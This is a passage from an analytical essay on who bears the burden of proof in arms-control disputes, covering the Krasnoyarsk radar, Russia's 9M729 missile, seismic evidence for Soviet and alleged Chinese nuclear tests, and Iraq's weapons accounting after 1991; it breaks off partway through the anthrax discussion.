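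By then the Soviet leadership was looking for a bargain. On 21 November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the heads of the KGB and the Defence Ministry, signed an internal memo, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. It proposes mothballing the radar if the United States did the same with its new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. The memo does not argue that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

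Podvig and Woolf think the complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some technical merit, because neither place is on the edge of American territory. The United States answered that it was modernising older radars, which the treaty allowed. It refused any trade and insisted that the Soviet Union tear down the Krasnoyarsk buildings to their foundations. In August 1988, it said that no new nuclear arms agreements were possible until that happened, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

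The Soviet Union stopped construction that October and offered to turn the site into an international space centre. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*) that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

In September 1989, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that he would dismantle the radar unconditionally. On 23 October, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, in the Los Angeles Times's translation (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He claimed that the leadership had needed four years to find out the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe this, partly because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Dismantling visibly began in May 1990, according to the Los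 Angeles Times's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

Former Soviet officials have since attributed the breach to the difficulty and expense of building on permafrost at Norilsk, a legal site in the far north that the military had chosen first. The government knew that Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty and expected the United States to treat the violation as a technicality.

Strong evidence left the Soviet Union with no believable defence, and Gorbachev's wish for a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons gave it a reason to admit the breach. Podvig and Woolf give the evidence much of the credit for the admission, but most of that evidence had been available since 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach only after it had a leader who wanted the new treaty.

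### A missile that flew from two launchers

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side had the right to inspect listed sites in the other's territory until May 2001. After that, they could rely only on national technical means.

The treaty did not ban missiles for ships or aircraft, and it let the parties test them on land from fixed launchers used only for testing. Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly exploited this exception in a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first flew a new cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, he said,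 the tests let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. Neither kind of flight looked like a breach on its own, so the charge depended on proof that both used the same missile.

Russia began testing the 9M729 in 2008, but the United States did not raise the matter with Russia until 2013 or accuse it publicly until July 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress that the missile could at first have been a legal one for ships or aircraft and that only the later tests showed otherwise, which helps explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports her testimony and some senators' suspicion that the administration had delayed to protect another arms treaty. Outsiders knew very little in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia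 Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted "wildly different range estimates" and speculated that the first flights might have stayed under the limit.

Russia denied the charge and complained that the United States had given it no evidence. By April 2017 the State Department said it had told Russia the internal designator of the mobile launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the missile as the 9M729, as CSIS reported in *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Coats described the two kinds of tests a year later. State Department officials told Ryan that they were withholding details to protect their sources and methods (*After the INF Treaty*, 2017).

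Coats interpreted Russia's requests for information as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation. He may be right, but an innocent government would also have asked for the evidence, so the requests are not a sign of guilt. Russia's claim that it did not know which missile the United States meant is harder to believe. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia could identify the missile, although they criticise the disclosures as piecemeal and opaque. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until the United States had published its name.

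The United States never released its evidence that the two series of tests had used the same missile, but it showed the evidence to some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. Podvig and Woolf think this evidence was convincing. They also report that Russia apparently maintained that a different missile had flown from the fixed launcher.

### Why a parked missile could not prove its range

On 4 December 2018 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to return to "full and verifiable compliance". When the two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, according to press reports, the Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not fly a forbidden distance, if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's top arms control official,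 said that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew, and that Russia could return to compliance only by verifiably destroying the missiles.

Eight days later Russia showed journalists and foreign military attachés the canister that holds a 9M729. It said the missile was slightly longer than the similar 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not increase its range. American and NATO officials stayed away and called the event a publicity exercise. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

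The display could not settle the question because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly before running out of fuel. That distance depends on the missile's fuel load, weight, altitude and flight path, none of which is visible from outside a canister.

A demonstration flight would not have been much better. If the missile had come down after 480 kilometres, observers would have learned only that it could fly at least that far, because Russia might have put in less fuel or chosen an inefficient route. Although a single flight of 600 kilometres could have disproved Russia's account, repeating the short flight would not have removed this doubt. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, had claimed that the missile flew its maximum range, less than 480 kilometres, in a test on 18 September 2017, and this claim has the same weakness.

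Taking a missile apart would have provided more useful evidence. Foreign experts could have picked one at random from a deployed battalion, weighed it, measured the fuel tank, examined the engine and then calculated the range. They could also have compared it with a 9M728 to see whether the extra length held a warhead or fuel. This would have tested Russia's explanation, although Russia would have had to reveal design secrets and could still have hidden longer-range missiles elsewhere.

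Russia could also have shown the missile that it said had flown from the fixed launcher. If this was a different weapon, it had a name, drawings and production records, so Russia would only have had to prove that something existed, not prove a negative. According to Coats, Russia refused to answer questions about those tests even though the United States had given it detailed information about the flights. Coats spoke for the accusing government, but if his account is accurate, this refusal is much stronger evidence against Russia than the inadequate display.

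Debris from the war in Ukraine has since made the charge more credible. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in February 2026, described fragments marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought the fragments probably came from the missile. Ukrainian prosecutors said a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 before killing five civilians near Lviv.

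Reuters could not verify where or when the fragments were photographed, and the prosecutors belong to a country at war with Russia. A flight in 2025 also does not prove what the missile could do in 2018, since Russia was free to modify it after the treaty ended. But Russia had denied that the missile could fly even 500 kilometres, and a false denial is a more likely explanation than a later modification that more than doubled its range.

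### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia answered the American accusation with three of its own, two of which it had been making since about 2000. Ryan, a retired US Army brigadier general, examined all three in 2017 and was often critical of his own government.

He rejects the charge that armed American drones are forbidden cruise missiles. The treaty bans missiles, and drones are not missiles because they are designed to return, even though they fit the treaty's broad description of an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift.

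Russia's complaint about the US target rockets used in missile-defence tests is more serious. The treaty allowed only existing types of booster stages for such rockets, but the United States had developed new ones. Ryan considers it debatable whether another exception covered them and thinks the programme deserved a review.

Russia's strongest charge concerned the MK-41 launcher, which the United States had installed in Romania to fire missile-defence interceptors. On ships, the same launcher also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range the treaty banned for land-based missiles. The United States replied that the launcher in Romania lacked the software and other equipment to fire a Tomahawk. Ryan finds this insufficient because the treaty banned launchers separately from their supporting equipment. He proposes visible, permanent changes to the land-based version so that Russia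 could distinguish it from the ship-based one.

The two countries had already agreed on something similar. In 2007 Russia tested a missile with several warheads that was essentially identical to an existing single-warhead type. According to Podvig and Woolf, both sides understood that this could count as a violation of another treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, but they agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red-painted box so that inspectors could distinguish the two types. The United States made no formal complaint.

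In the MK-41 dispute the United States was the accused state, and it faced much the same difficulty as Russia in having to show that a launcher lacked a capability. By rejecting the exchange in Geneva, it gave up a chance to examine the 9M729 and answer a reasonable complaint. Still, that complaint was no defence to the original charge against Russia. Ryan points out that Russia appeared to have tested and deployed its missile, while the American launcher's capability was untested and unintended.

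### Does the accuser have to say what would count as proof?

It seems unfair to tell a government to prove its compliance without saying what proof would be enough. Podvig and Woolf describe this problem in the early years of the INF dispute. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an inadvertent one, before it would discuss solutions. Russia claimed it had too little information to know what the United States would accept.

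The American demand over the Krasnoyarsk radar was clear, and satellites could confirm whether the Soviet Union had met it. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a U.S. State Department memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, lists ways to make compliance less humiliating, such as building a space facility on the site or issuing a statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty.

From December 2017, American officials were equally clear that Russia had to eliminate the 9M729. This would have remedied a violation, but it gave Russia no way to prove that it had not committed one. If Russia had been innocent, meeting the demand would have meant destroying a legal weapon. The demand makes sense on the American view of the facts, because the treaty treated all missiles of a type alike. Once the United States had concluded that the 9M729 had flown too far from the fixed launcher, no later display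 could make the type legal. Russia could then have defended itself only by challenging the evidence about those flights, but the United States would not release that evidence.

The need to protect sources does not fully excuse keeping the criteria for compliance secret. The United States could have asked to measure the fuel tank of a randomly chosen missile without revealing how it had learned about the tests. The risk that a violator will prepare for an examination it knows about in advance is a good reason to choose the missile at random, but not to withhold the criteria.

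But the principle is too broad if it lets the accused stay silent until the accuser has defined sufficient proof. The United States had given Russia the coordinates of particular tests, and Russia could have said which missile it had launched there even without knowing whether the answer would satisfy anyone. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to explain what it knew about its own waters, even though nobody had told it in advance which explanation would be good enough. It is therefore fair to hold Russia's silence about the tests against it. The failure of its display deserves much less weight, because the United States had already said that no inspection would be enough.

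Governments outside the dispute could check more of the evidence on Krasnoyarsk than on the 9M729. Anyone with a satellite image could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the argument was mainly about its purpose. The missile's test flights left no comparable public record. A government without access to the American intelligence had to take the word of either the United States or Russia, and the United States had been just as confident in its yellow rain accusations. The agreement of NATO allies was some reassurance, but confirmation from a neutral state would have counted for more because the allies depended on American protection.

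If such a government had placed the burden of proof on the accuser, it would probably have had to treat Russia as compliant in 2018. The debris in Ukraine suggests that it would have missed a violation. The treaty could have reduced this risk by requiring each side to announce long-range tests from fixed launchers and to show the other side the missile it had used. Outsiders could then have compared that missile with the 9M729 without seeing any American intelligence.

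## Suspected nuclear tests: the Soviet Union in the 1980s and China in 2026

Outsiders could check little of the evidence about the Russian missile. Underground nuclear explosions are easier to observe because seismometers in other countries can record the shaking. In the 1980s the United States used such records to accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of its tests, but its method overestimated their size. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test. The public evidence was a signal so weak that independent seismologists could not say what had caused it.

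### A formula fitted to the wrong rock

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Under Reagan, arguments over Soviet cheating kept it in what Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, called "Senate limbo". It entered into force only in 1990, although both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime.

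The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so its analysts estimated an explosion's yield, or explosive force, from its seismic magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means ten times as much ground motion. The usual formula is:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Seismologists find the constants a and b by fitting the formula to explosions whose yields they know. For the United States, these were mostly its own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves better. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk.

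In the formula magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons), commonly used values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. If the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada values to that reading would calculate (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.667, which gives a yield of 10^2.667, or roughly 460 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

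American officials allowed for the difference in rock, so their estimates were not this far off, but many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small. In January 1984, Reagan's first report to Congress on Soviet violations, which also contained the yellow rain charge, called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the limit but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous.

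Even a well-fitted formula leaves random error. If the magnitude reading for a 150-kiloton test is 0.1 units too high, the Semipalatinsk formula gives 204 kilotons, and if it is 0.1 too low, the formula gives 110. A country that always tests right at the limit will appear to exceed it about half the time. Analysts can average out such errors over many tests, but the error caused by the rock pushed every estimate in the same direction, so each new Soviet test seemed to confirm a pattern of cheating.

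The correction began in 1986, when the CIA adopted a method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. That August and September, each country let the other measure one explosion at its test site with a cable buried near the bomb, a method that did not depend on the seismic formula. A new protocol in 1990 gave both sides the right to make such measurements at larger tests.

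The Soviet Union could have helped earlier by revealing the yields of some past tests. The 1974 treaty required both sides to exchange such data, but only when they ratified it. American doubts about verification delayed ratification, and with it the data that could have reduced those doubts. If the treaty had presumed a breach whenever an estimate exceeded 150 kilotons, the Soviet Union would have had to rebut estimates inflated by an error in the American method, probably with figures that the United States could not check and would not have believed.

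### Sensors without inspectors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size. It is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine have not. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty has not entered into force, but its signatories have already built most of its monitoring system. A provisional organisation in Vienna runs 307 of the 337 planned facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. They can operate now because governments host and pay for them voluntarily. On-site inspections would send inspectors into a country that might not want them, and states will have the right to request one only once the treaty is in force. The formal procedures for consultation and clarification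 are also unavailable until then. Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, told diplomats in Geneva that the sensors were "never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

Even with the treaty in force, member states would decide who had broken it. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that they, rather than the organisation, make the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. The organisation would supply better evidence, but each government would still apply its own standard of proof.

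### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, also alleged that China had hidden its testing with a method called decoupling and was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it had not concluded that China had violated its obligations.

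The CTBTO replied the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that on 22 June 2020 its system had recorded nothing that looked like a nuclear test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. He said the system could detect nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the system had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, but said it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone.

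Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the two events only after 11 days. Its statements are compatible, since sensors can record signals of unknown origin without recording any that have the characteristics of a nuclear test. But readers of the first statement could easily have thought that the sensors had recorded nothing. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, quote only the first statement, in support of their finding that there were no signs of a test.

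In a study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur, China's test site, from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, so a test could have taken place in another part of it, and an explosion in a tunnel may leave nothing visible from above. Rodgers and Bermudez rightly conclude that the images neither support nor disprove the charge.

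China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

### What a magnitude of 2.75 can show

The ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The ground motion in 2020 was therefore about 140 times weaker than in the smallest of them. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal and noted that its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as they often are in explosions. But a small earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes its head of seismology, Ben Dando, as saying there was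 no "really strong conclusive evidence".

A few tons of ordinary explosives could also have produced the signal, the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). In 1997, the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

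The yield estimate here also depends heavily on the choice of formula, which reflects assumptions about the rock. For a magnitude of 2.75, the Semipalatinsk constants give about 5 tons and the Nevada constants about 36. Neither result is reliable, because both formulas come from far larger explosions. NORSAR's own range is 3 to 15 tonnes, and Yeaw gave 10 tons for an unmuffled nuclear explosion.

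None of these figures comes near "hundreds of tons". SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis published in August by a German foreign policy institute, reaches that range by multiplying Yeaw's 10 tons by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling. It then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments with ordinary explosives are less powerful. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to believe it did is the suspicion that the explosion was nuclear. By the same reasoning, almost any small tremor near a test site could be a large hidden test.

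SWP also describes the seismic evidence more confidently than the specialists do. It says that the pattern fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining explosion, and that the second signal came from the ground collapsing after the first. Such a collapse can occur, but so can two small earthquakes in quick succession. Osugi notes that the published locations of the two signals lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site, although SWP places the event beneath it. The locations are also about 60 kilometres apart, while an explosion and the collapse it causes should be in the same place. This does not rule out a test, because NORSAR says that a single station cannot fix the location precisely, but the same uncertainty means that an accuser cannot use the location as evidence of a test either.

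The uncertainty would also have complicated an inspection. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart, so one area could not have included both published locations.

Better processing of old recordings can reveal events too weak for the standard procedure to detect. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the system's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those of 76 known events in and around the region. The search found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June, although the organisation's official bulletin lists only one in the area for that period. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst had reviewed these automatic detections, and Kitov did not identify any of them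 as a nuclear test.

The search covered more than half a million square kilometres, and most of the events came from places already known to be active. It therefore does not show how often such signals come from near the test site. An accuser would need that figure as a control, like the wind readings for the rest of April at Sverdlovsk. If similar pairs of signals occur there every month, the 2020 pair is very weak evidence of a test.

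When the signal is stronger, seismologists can often tell an earthquake from a nuclear test. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examined a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. If the treaty had presumed a breach whenever the ground shook near a test site, China would have had to prove that this earthquake was not a nuclear test.

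A compliant state and a violator whose tests fall below the detection limit can produce the same seismic readings, so whichever country bore the burden of proof would lose on the seismic evidence alone.

### American intelligence that nobody else has seen

The American case may rest on more than seismic data. Christopher Ford, the former official who publicly named the 9M729 missile, considers the charge "highly credible". In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) argues that the United States could have known about Chinese preparations only from intelligence. He also helped write the State Department's 2020 compliance report, which had a classified annex on Chinese testing. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

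Ford probably has a point, since a seismometer cannot record plans for tests. But evidence of preparations does not show what happened on a particular day. His long experience is also a reason for caution, because he is defending a position he helped build and recommending a policy he proposed years earlier. A government without access to the files is in the same position as it was over the 9M729, except that no group of allies has publicly confirmed the American conclusion.

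### How much is zero?

The 1996 treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion" without defining an explosion. The United States, Britain and France follow a "zero yield" standard, under which no experiment may set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Despite the name, permitted experiments still release a trace of nuclear energy. According to SWP, the United States has carried out 34 of these subcritical experiments since 1992.

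Liang writes that all the negotiating governments understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez say that no agreed definition exists and that the exact line is technically hard to draw. Both can be true, since negotiators may have shared an understanding without writing it into the treaty. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that China and Russia had watered down a joint statement that would have confirmed that understanding. If so, they may have wanted to allow very small nuclear yields, although the claim comes from the accusing side.

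The definition matters most for experiments that barely start a chain reaction. It would not permit a nuclear explosion of 200 tons, or even 10. The treaty bans tests of hundreds of tons even though, as Michigan Public (2026) reports, they might have a fairly benign purpose, such as making sure that warheads cannot explode by accident.

A zero-yield ban also leaves a wide range of violations that sensors cannot reliably identify. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the United States insists on testing, the powers could permit and openly monitor very small tests, perhaps up to 500 tons. That would bring the legal limit closer to what sensors can detect, but governments would again argue, as they did in the 1980s, about whether a reading just over the limit showed a violation or a measurement error.

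### Blocked data and unreleased recordings

China hosts some of the treaty's monitoring stations. In its 2020 report, the State Department accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from them to Vienna. If a government switches off a sensor near its own test site, others have reason to ask why. The International Court of Justice has sometimes drawn inferences from missing evidence.

The gaps are weak evidence for the charge about 22 June 2020, however. The report described China's conduct in 2019. In April 2020 a spokeswoman for the treaty organisation told the Wall Street Journal that data from China's five stations had flowed continuously since the end of August 2019, after an interruption that began in 2018. Unless there was another gap in June, China was not withholding those data at the time of the alleged test. Its duty to transmit them is also less clear while the treaty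 is not in force. A gap would be stronger evidence if it coincided with a suspicious signal at a foreign station and China could not show a technical fault.

The data that China has probably not shared is a better basis for an adverse inference. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings that could settle the matter, and suggested encouraging China to share them. A compliant state would normally have such recordings, and sharing a few minutes of data from 2020 would reveal far less than an inspection of the test site. China might still fear that the recordings would expose lawful military experiments or show how well its network works.

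SWP goes further, arguing that if China does not respond transparently, there are "strong grounds for concluding" that the event was a secret nuclear test. This puts too much weight on silence. If the signals came from a small earthquake, the Chinese government may know no more about them than NORSAR does and cannot be expected to explain them. But it could release the recordings whatever the cause. The United States should therefore ask for data from named stations around 09:18. Governments could reasonably treat a refusal as evidence against China, but it would only add to the other evidence, which is weak.

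### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, before the United States publicly accused China, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. His energy secretary soon played this down. But in his Geneva speech, immediately before accusing China, DiNanno said the phrase referred to Russian and Chinese tests. According to SWP, the American moratorium contains a clause that allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. An American finding that China tested could therefore release the United States from its own moratorium.

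Ford understands the policy as permission for small nuclear tests, and supports it. He expects the United States to conduct them "at least until our adversaries convince us that they've stopped". That would place the burden of proof on China and Russia, which would have to show that they were not conducting tests too small for the sensors to identify. It is hard to see how they could do so without inspections. Once the United States began testing, China and Russia could demand the same proof from it, and every side would have a reason to continue.

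Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, proposes technical talks on voluntary measures to detect and deter very small tests. In the group's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he warns that American tests would be technically unnecessary and would lead other countries to test too. Rodgers and Bermudez recommend reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. The Biden administration had invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Their refusal to inspect an American site is weak evidence of what they do at their own, but China's denial would be harder to believe if it also refused reciprocal visits to Lop Nur.

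The United States is also trying to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, and on 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which would explain why American statements became much firmer. If so, the United States could publish its comparison of the experiments with the 2020 data without exposing any spies, and seismologists in neutral countries could try to reproduce it.

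## Iraq 1991 to 2003: a burden placed on the accused state

Ford would put the burden on China and Russia to convince the United States that they are not testing. The UN Security Council put a similar burden on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War by refusing to lift sanctions until Iraq accounted for all its banned weapons. Inspectors worked in the country for about eight of the next twelve years. They could search buildings, but they had not seen Iraq secretly destroy most of the weapons in the summer of 1991. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded because, they said, Iraq still had such weapons. American investigators later concluded that the stockpiles had been gone since 1991.

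### What the Security Council demanded

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Within 15 days, Iraq had to declare the location, amount and type of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and any material for nuclear weapons. It then had to let international inspectors remove these items, destroy them or supervise their destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest.

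The resolution's rule on sanctions in effect placed the burden of proof on Iraq, although the text does not mention one. Other countries could buy Iraqi goods again only once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, so the sanctions stayed in place as long as the evidence was inconclusive. A permanent member could also use its veto to keep them in place, whereas a veto in the Council usually protects an accused state.

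The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gives its text and the speeches after the vote. The Council decided that Iraq was already in "material breach", treaty law's term for violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, including 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. Inspectors could enter any site, including the presidential palaces, and interview anyone in private.

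Paragraph 4 defined a further material breach as "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declarations "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully. Read literally, this requires both. But the UN's summary of the resolution mentions only the false statements and omissions. On that reading, a single wrong figure could have been enough. The resolution did not specify how serious an omission had to be or how sure the Council had to be that a statement was false.

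The resolution defined a breach but did not settle who could act on one, and the members disagreed about what would follow. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not by itself authorise war. But he added that it did not stop any state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing earlier UN resolutions. Britain's ambassador said the matter would return to the Council for discussion, while Mexico's insisted that force required the Council's explicit authorisation.

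### A record of concealment

The Council had good reasons to distrust Iraq. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, describes how Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and in 1991 falsely declared that it had no biological or nuclear weapons programme. Iraq's main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, had produced more than 27,000 litres of biological agents, but officials converted it into a civilian plant and presented it to inspectors as one.

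By early 1995 UNSCOM had collected overwhelming evidence of a biological programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but denied ever putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq blamed the concealment on him, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and eventually declared that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and other agents. Until 1995 it also admitted to making only a few grams of the nerve agent VX, but it later declared 3.9 tonnes.

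This history justified a rebuttable presumption that Iraq still had banned weapons. The presumption rested on Iraq's admitted past possession of them, a much stronger basis than the germ collections in Ukraine. Iraq also controlled the witnesses and whatever records remained. But its earlier lies were better evidence that a new declaration might be false than of how many weapons it still had.

### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

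Iraqi officials later said they had kept some weapons for about two months after Resolution 687 because they thought the country's existence was at risk. They said Hussein Kamal ordered the weapons destroyed in July 1991. Iraq carried out the order without inspectors, although the resolution required international supervision. It told UNSCOM that it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process".

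The secret destruction prolonged the process by more than a decade. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork. To support this claim for VX, it gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of oral orders to destroy any evidence of the agent. The notes help explain why the VX records were missing, but they also show that Iraq had tried to hide the programme.

Inspectors could confirm that Iraq had destroyed something, but not how much. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the site where Iraq said it had dumped its stock, but could not tell from it how much Iraq had dumped or when. The VX sites contained breakdown products of the nerve agent, but inspectors could not reliably calculate the original amount.

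Iraq's best documentary evidence that no VX remained was its storage inventories from the end of 1990, which listed none. But these inventories contradicted Iraq's own declaration that it made 1.5 tonnes in 1990 and destroyed them in the summer of 1991, because that VX or its precursor should have been on the lists.

In February 2003 Iraq proposed measuring the remains in the soil. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003) reported that Iraq would soon submit its method for both VX and anthrax. UNMOVIC doubted that the result would be accurate enough. It also said that the main question about the VX was whether Iraq had made it pure and stable enough to store. Measuring the amount dumped would not answer that, so Iraq could have proved that it dumped 1.5 tonnes of VX and still not have met its burden of proof.

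### How a gap in the anthrax accounts became a stockpile

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax. It said that about 3,400 litres were left after it filled its weapons, and that it destroyed this remainder at Al Hakam in July and August 1991.

UNSCOM checked Iraq's declared production of 8,445 litres in two ways. The available equipment could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and the missing growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, could have supported 15,000 to 25,000. Iraq could therefore have made about 6,600 to 30,600 litres more than it declared, though its actual production may have been far lower than these estimates.

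UNMOVIC looked for evidence of actual production and reasoned as follows:

1. Iraq probably made about 7,000 more litres in early January 1991. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any, and a scientist there said the fermenters had been running that month. Together with Al Hakam, the plant could have made 7,000 litres in two weeks from 140 kilograms of yeast extract. Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.
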